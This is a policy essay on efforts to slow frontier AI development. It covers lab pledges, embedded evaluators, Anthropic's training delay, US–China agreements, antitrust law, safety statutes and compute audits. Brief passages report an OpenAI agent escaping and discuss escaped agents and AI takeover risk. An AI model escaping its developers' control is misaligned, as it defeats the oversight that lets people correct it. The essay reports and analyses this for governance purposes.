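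Researchers quickly pointed out that OpenAI's programme fell short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

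Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought it might satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI's announcement cited without mentioning Altman's pledge. If so, OpenAI could use the weaker joint commitment to present a partial step as fulfilling a promise.

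Anthropic's unilateral step therefore drew a response, but one smaller than the step itself, as with most conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment. OpenAI also had its own reason to invite outsiders after the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's example may not fully explain the response.

### What the evaluators could tell the public

METR's first results under the new arrangement show why the right to publish matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what kinds are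 missing but cannot judge the evidence themselves.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders with private data can now say that a company may have misjudged its own model, but they cannot force it to act.

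Both METR's access and its right to disagree were new. METR had written its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it was based only on the company's own risk report. With deeper access, METR learned more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

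Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The November disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government supervisors, an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, although everyone would notice.

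### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

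Unlike the summer pauses, this one did not follow an incident. In February, Anthropic had replaced its general promise to pause with narrower duties. Amodei described the delay as a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

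Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let this happen without human intervention and understanding.

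Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for the whole industry of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 46 of every 60 days. With a 60-day wait, they are always one model behind, because each model becomes available only when its successor is finished.

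The waiting period was one of five parts of the law he outlined. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and admit embedded evaluators. The last part would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety had improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic committed unconditionally to a short wait and offered to accept the longer one only if it applied to everyone. It made that offer to lawmakers, and did not tell rivals how much it would slow down if they did.

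### How much the November steps slow AI down

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it if the delay set back all its work. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used to model a pause.

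The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January and use the improvements when pretraining starts. Lifland's estimate is about when dangerous AI arrives, while Amodei was describing the harm to Anthropic's competitive position, which could be larger if the new model reaches customers late.

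Lifland expected more from the waiting period. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts from his group's own model.

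Lifland thought none of this was enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, and he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and international agreement. He also prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds. Such limits can apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, whereas he expects disputes whenever a government has to judge whether a particular model's risk is acceptable.

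Amodei's strategy is to raise safety standards from a leading position, which he concedes also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can influence its rivals, though less strongly. An unconditional commitment to stay slightly behind the leader would therefore give up some influence but add less to the race.

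### What the steps cost and who could check them

The pauses and the November delay sacrificed more than the September endorsements did, since they used up time that a company could have spent training. But outsiders had little way to measure how much. One LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to a later stage of training. A company could then describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as restraint. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a trick because the claim was so public.

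METR's team is better placed than a rival to answer this question, because it works inside the company and part of its role is to verify safety commitments. Rivals cannot see which model Anthropic's researchers use each day, so they would also have to rely on METR or Anthropic's word about the 14-day wait. METR has an agreement with OpenAI too, so if both companies allowed it, METR could confirm to each that the other was keeping a pledge without revealing technical secrets. However, OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and monitoring, not the speed of development.

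In November, OpenAI made its pace somewhat easier to see. As well as admitting assessors, it released data on how well its successive models predict unseen text, a basic measure of pretraining progress. Rivals can use such data to tell whether a company has been speeding up or slowing down, although the company chooses when to publish it.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced its delay. If investors reward restraint, a company can exercise more of it, but its restraint is then a weaker sign of sincerity, because an insincere company would want the same reward. One morning's trading is weak evidence of whether they do. Weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have moved the price.

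Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, so as of 5 December it is too soon to say whether rivals will match it. OpenAI's earlier pauses came in response to its own incidents. So far, the evaluator pledge is the only unilateral step of 2026 that a named rival promised to copy and then partly copied.

### Whether the calls serve the leading companies

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeals were a ploy for the coming elections or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. The companies had other motives for appearing careful. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it disliked.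 On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

By Sacks's test, the companies did act. OpenAI paused training within two weeks, and Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections, too late to affect the vote. But OpenAI was reacting to an escape by its own agent, and Anthropic's delay was small by Lifland's estimate. Neither company unilaterally adopted the limits it wanted for everyone.

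A company can sincerely ask for shared limits even if it would race without them, because in the prisoner's dilemma both companies gain from a rule that restrains them equally. Such a rule could also make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Mandatory assessments and licensed testing need specialist staff, which a company preparing to spend $1 billion on evaluation can afford more easily than a start-up. The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would first restrain the company with the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up.

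## Commitments between governments on AI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on the speed of AI development that no company could impose on its rivals. Governments could impose such limits at home and negotiate them with other governments, but their promises to one another about AI have mostly concerned weapons. Neither the United States nor China has promised the other to slow down its AI companies.

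| Date | What governments promised | Form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Responsible use of military AI | National pledge that others could join | Issued it | Did not join |
| September 2024 | A "blueprint" for military AI | Summit statement | Joined | Declined |
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders | Joined | Joined |
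| February 2026 | Principles for military AI | Summit statement | Declined | Declined |
| September 2026 | A hotline for AI incidents | Arrangement between two states | Joined | Joined |
| November 2026 | To draft rules on autonomous weapons | Agreement to negotiate | Joined | Joined |

### Promises about military AI

The United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise, for example, that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses of AI and that operators will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises are unconditional, and the declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Other countries also joined the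 American anti-satellite pledge of 2022, again without China and Russia.

The first version of the declaration also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to such control in 2022. China followed on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

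Outsiders cannot check this promise, but it is fairly credible because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war without him. It is also narrow, since the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. The blueprint from a summit in Seoul two months earlier called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it. A leader with a couple of minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack could keep the Lima promise while still depending on that system.

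About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul blueprint, while roughly 30 others that attended, including China, did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final statement, and both the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be more restricted than their adversaries. Neither summit statement was legally binding, so in A Coruña the two strongest military powers declined even a political obligation.

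On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

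### The incident hotline

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in his second essay on pacing. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not require either government to restrict what it does with AI, and each decides for itself what to report.

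The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had hoped for more from that month's dialogue on AI between the two governments. It urged them to share their fears of losing control of AI models and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. Neither government seemed receptive. Ten days before the two presidents met, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as fear-mongering.

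### How far a leading country can slow down alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. But in passages quoted by Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he wrote that a slowdown by American companies alone should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that the slowdown was meant to prevent, or, if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily.

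If the United States leads China by six months, or 26 weeks, a six-week delay to all American development would cut the lead to 20 weeks. Anthropic announced a delay of that length in November. Four such delays would leave a lead of two weeks, and a fifth would put China four weeks ahead.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not change the total. If the leader works at a fraction v of full speed while the follower continues at full speed, a lead of L months lasts for

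L/(1 − v) months.

If the leader slows to half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. The leader does six months' work in that time, so it again delays its progress by six months.

This calculation assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, partly because American companies would have less capable models. In Gan's model, this effect lets the leader pause for twice as long as its lead. The newsletter post *America First* assumes that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and points out that the case for global coordination depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

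A company's delay may shorten the national lead by much less than the length of the delay. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay shortens it by two or three days, which is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. But such a delay also gives safety researchers little extra time before those capabilities arrive.

Even a full six months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. To get the rest, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down, and he proposes trying both. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on technology exports could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

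In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that "lead" is too vague to support this argument. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and a higher test score does not by itself win wars. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that Chinese AI would stay under the Chinese state's control. Amodei partly allows for this, since he treats an accident in China and Chinese military dominance as separate dangers.

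Bauschard's other objection is harder to answer. If China expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might act first, for example against Taiwan. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it could also make a Chinese attack more likely.

### From a narrow ban to a speed limit

Amodei thinks some agreements with China are much more realistic than others. The agreements he describes range from bans on narrow, dangerous uses of AI, which would be easier to reach, to a limit on the speed of development. He told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce bioterrorism weapons. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said, a remark that Shultz found insulting.

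Neither government gains if terrorists can make a pathogen, so each has a reason to prevent it whatever the other does. A treaty would mostly confirm what both already want, as with human control of nuclear weapons. A limit on the pace of AI development would require each side to give up something it values and trust that the other is not advancing in secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei supports coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible" and stresses the difficulty of verifying compliance. He would support a pause, the most demanding of these commitments, only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

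Verification might partly substitute for trust between the United States and China. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two governments would agree in advance which developments should make both slow down. This if-then commitment would not require them to agree today on how dangerous AI is, but they would still have to agree on whether a warning sign had appeared, perhaps in a laboratory that only one of them could enter.

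### Pausing first

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would reverse Amodei's order. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, it should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and should then go as slowly as it can without losing while looking for ways to slow China down.

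So neither plan would let China win. Amodei would use the lead mainly for safety research. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for that to be enough, so he would use part of it to get a deal.

Whether a pause is a good bet for the United States depends on how likely it is to change China's mind. Suppose the United States loses 1 unit of value for each month of lead it gives up and gains 10 from a mutual slowdown. A two-month pause would then be worth trying if it raised the chance of a deal by at least 20 percentage points. The same pause would be a worse bet if the lead were only three months, because most of the lead would be gone before talks had properly begun.

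A two-month American pause would give China some evidence that the United States did not plan to race, since a country planning to race would not want to lose the time. But a country confident of staying ahead could also stop for two months and then resume. Even a sincere pause may not be enough to persuade the other side to stop, since the United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout Gorbachev's 19-month halt on Soviet tests.

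### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, and has drafted a treaty to delay it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until researchers had developed proper safeguards, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted large-scale training and dangerous research, and would track AI chips to check that members complied.

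The drafters do not rely on readers sharing MIRI's pessimism. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and ask how governments should respond even if it is no higher. They also concede that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and authoritarian governments might find ways to exploit the new controls.

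That last sacrifice makes the draft a different kind of offer to China. A speed limit that held both countries to the same pace would preserve a six-month American lead for as long as the limit lasted. The treaty would require more of both countries, but it would not require China to accept second place. The drafters do not expect governments to adopt it immediately and suggest stages that would build up to the final agreement.

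### How China has responded

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering would hamper global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the ministry was responding to Amodei's call for continued restrictions on chip sales. Chinese officials also called the proposal a Cold War tactic. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) links this charge to Amodei's demands in the same essay that Washington refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

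*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who argued that Americans who wanted to slow down AI and Americans who refused both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts called for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance.

Chinese academics had raised more detailed objections in June, after Anthropic's first call for a way to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic wanted a conditional pause in which laboratories in several countries stopped together, subject to verification. But the Fudan researchers doubted that anyone could verify it:

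- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect new algorithms.
- American AI is moving onto classified military networks, which are even harder to inspect.
- AI could pass through several generations while governments negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would remain outside an agreement between leading companies.

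The researchers also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before it published its proposal, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. It had reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. The researchers warned that a pause led by companies could become a rhetorical tool in competition between states.

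A reader who distrusts Anthropic can still ask whether its proposal would work. The Fudan group's points about verification matter more to that question than its other points, and they would apply equally to a pause proposed by China.

Official statements also give an incomplete picture of Chinese opinion. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that people in China's technology and policy communities, much like their American counterparts, were mostly sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. That leaves more room for negotiation than the foreign ministry's language suggests, though it does not mean the government would accept a limit.

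### Export controls and the offer to China

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims conflict if China expects the controls to continue whatever it does. A reciprocal offer promises a rival something in return for its restraint, but China would still be unable to buy the restricted chips if it slowed down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI have already hindered an international safety framework.

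This could prevent a deal. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, China would get 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing. If being held in second place reduced the value of mutual restraint by 2.5, China would get only 0.5 from it, and would prefer to race even if it fully trusted the United States to keep its word.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. In the example, China would accept the payoff of 0.5 if American pressure pushed its payoff from racing below that. But the threat works only if the United States would ease the pressure once China agreed, and China could doubt that it would.

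Easing export controls on chips would make a deal attractive to China but also easier to break. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up too quickly for an agreement to work at the assumed cost of monitoring. The United States could reduce this risk by allowing sales only to data centres that inspectors can monitor, but China would then have to accept foreign inspection of its most important computers.

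## Law and verification behind company pledges

American courts and regulators have power over the American companies that made most of the safety pledges, though they cannot inspect Chinese data centres. Under American law, a company can usually promise restraint on its own with little legal risk, but a reciprocal promise between rivals may be illegal.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be unlawful

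Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause might be illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

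A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, which is based on the idea that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with them. But it could take years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

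The features that make a reciprocal pledge credible also increase the legal risk. Companies need clear terms, ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

In September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit alleging that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. Similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, but companies now know that even loose public endorsements can get them sued.

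### Forms that carry less risk

Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
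- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another. This carries the most risk.

A company could play tit-for-tat by slowing down, watching its rivals and speeding up again if they did not follow. Antitrust law generally allows rivals to match each other if they act independently. Announcing the plan is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated an offer to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons that had used a call with investors to offer its rival an end to a price war. A public promise to slow down "if our two largest competitors do" has a similar form,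 though a different purpose.

Companies could also set common safety standards and leave each other free to choose how fast to develop AI. The September White House accord takes this approach, requiring controls and audits without limiting output. Companies that notify the government of a joint safety research venture also get some protection, because antitrust plaintiffs can then recover only their actual losses. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

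However, sharing information can itself violate antitrust law. ProMarket raised this concern about Project Glasswing, a coalition Anthropic formed to find and fix software flaws with its Mythos model. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said AI companies must not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

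Those rules are unusually unclear now. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and that the two agencies asked in February 2026 what should replace them. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI but saw value in new guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter does not stop customers or states from suing.

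Companies get stronger protection when the government takes part. The Defense Production Act gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

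### Whether a joint slowdown protects the largest companies

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Critics fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as other companies are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

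How a slowdown affects competition between AI companies depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, smaller companies gain time to catch up. If everyone must keep to the same pace, the leaders stay ahead and can spend less on research without fear of losing their position. Strict safety rules could add to the leaders' advantage, as David Sacks complains in Fortune (2026).

A slowdown could avoid some of this harm by covering only companies near the frontier and ending on a fixed date. But the more freedom it leaves companies just behind the leaders, the sooner one of them could build the dangerous model that the leaders postponed.

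### State laws on safety frameworks

A safety pledge published on a company's website is usually not a contract, so a rival or a citizen cannot sue over it. It becomes enforceable when a law requires the company to keep it.

California's SB 53 has given company safety pledges legal force since January 2026. A company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about complying with it.

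New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Companies still write their own frameworks. California lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would now require companies to explain changes like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025, but would not prevent such changes.

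A company can also keep its most demanding promises in a document separate from its legal compliance framework. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. Only bad publicity or the prospect of many violations at once would deter a company that expects to gain much more than that by breaking its framework.

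### Deceptive claims and court orders

The FTC can act against a company whose claims mislead consumers about something that matters to them. This authority covers promises that no AI law mentions. If a company says outside experts test every model before release when they do not, the claim is deceptive. A promise to pause "if the risks become unacceptable" is much harder to challenge. A company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer misleading anyone about its future conduct.

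In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks that order. Such investigations could discourage deception, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

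Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models without independent safeguards. An injunction would be stronger than a company's own policy because a judge can punish the company for disobeying it and the company cannot rewrite it. OpenAI would have to comply whatever its rivals did, which would make its restraint highly credible but leave other developers free to race.

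### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, as a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

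Under that chapter, a company continues developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. It must send the European Commission its framework, and any updates, within five business days of confirming each. A company that leaves the code must still obey the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than the American state fines. But companies choose the criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to show that a company's criteria or judgement were inadequate.

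### Anthropic's trust and founders

A company can also give someone inside it the power to resist pressure to break a promise. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares describes two such arrangements. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They can give away most of their wealth without losing this control. It ends only if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

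These arrangements make it easier for Anthropic to keep an expensive promise, because investors who want a faster release cannot replace the board. They do much less to stop the founders and directors from changing their own minds. The trust could elect new directors, but its powers can be amended. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider its mission as well as profit. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

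Rivals cannot see most of this from outside. A board member may learn of a breach within days, but a competitor relying on the promise does not find out until someone tells it.

### Auditing how companies use computing power

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make a company's pace visible. Their proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every task that runs on its AI chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
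2. AI models and staff sort the tasks into capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

Companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the shares for safeguards and other research rise from 4 to 11 percent each. A company could then earn more from its existing models while it held back new ones, so the cap would cost it less than if it left the chips idle.

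On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to put stronger rules in place. A year is much longer than the delay their colleague Lifland expected from a legal waiting period. Both estimates come from the same small group, and nobody has tried such a cap.

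Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, expects a cap to delay a training run and also to limit the experiments researchers need to improve their methods in the meantime.

### How a company could evade the audit

According to Lifland, a company can defeat an audit by mislabelling the work that auditors see or by doing forbidden work on chips they do not see. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about mislabelled research and about computing power outside the company. For example, a company could pay another firm to generate training data with AI, and the work would not appear in its own logs. It could also learn from its customers' use of its models.

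Inspectors can identify a chemical agent by testing it, but auditors of AI companies have to judge what a computation is for, and research on how to control a model may also make it more useful. AI Futures Project suggests avoiding this judgement by requiring companies to publish most of the code and results from their safety research. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

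Random samples can catch some mislabelling. Suppose a company secretly uses a tenth of the computing power it labels harmless for capabilities research. If its report describes 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is mislabelled. If only 2 percent of the computing power is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent in one report and 91 percent over four reports, which cover about two months. Readers must still recognise that the description is false.

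Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown if companies had a strong reason to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent of a company's total computing power. If that much went uncounted, a company that reported devoting 15 percent to capabilities research could be devoting 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than allowed.

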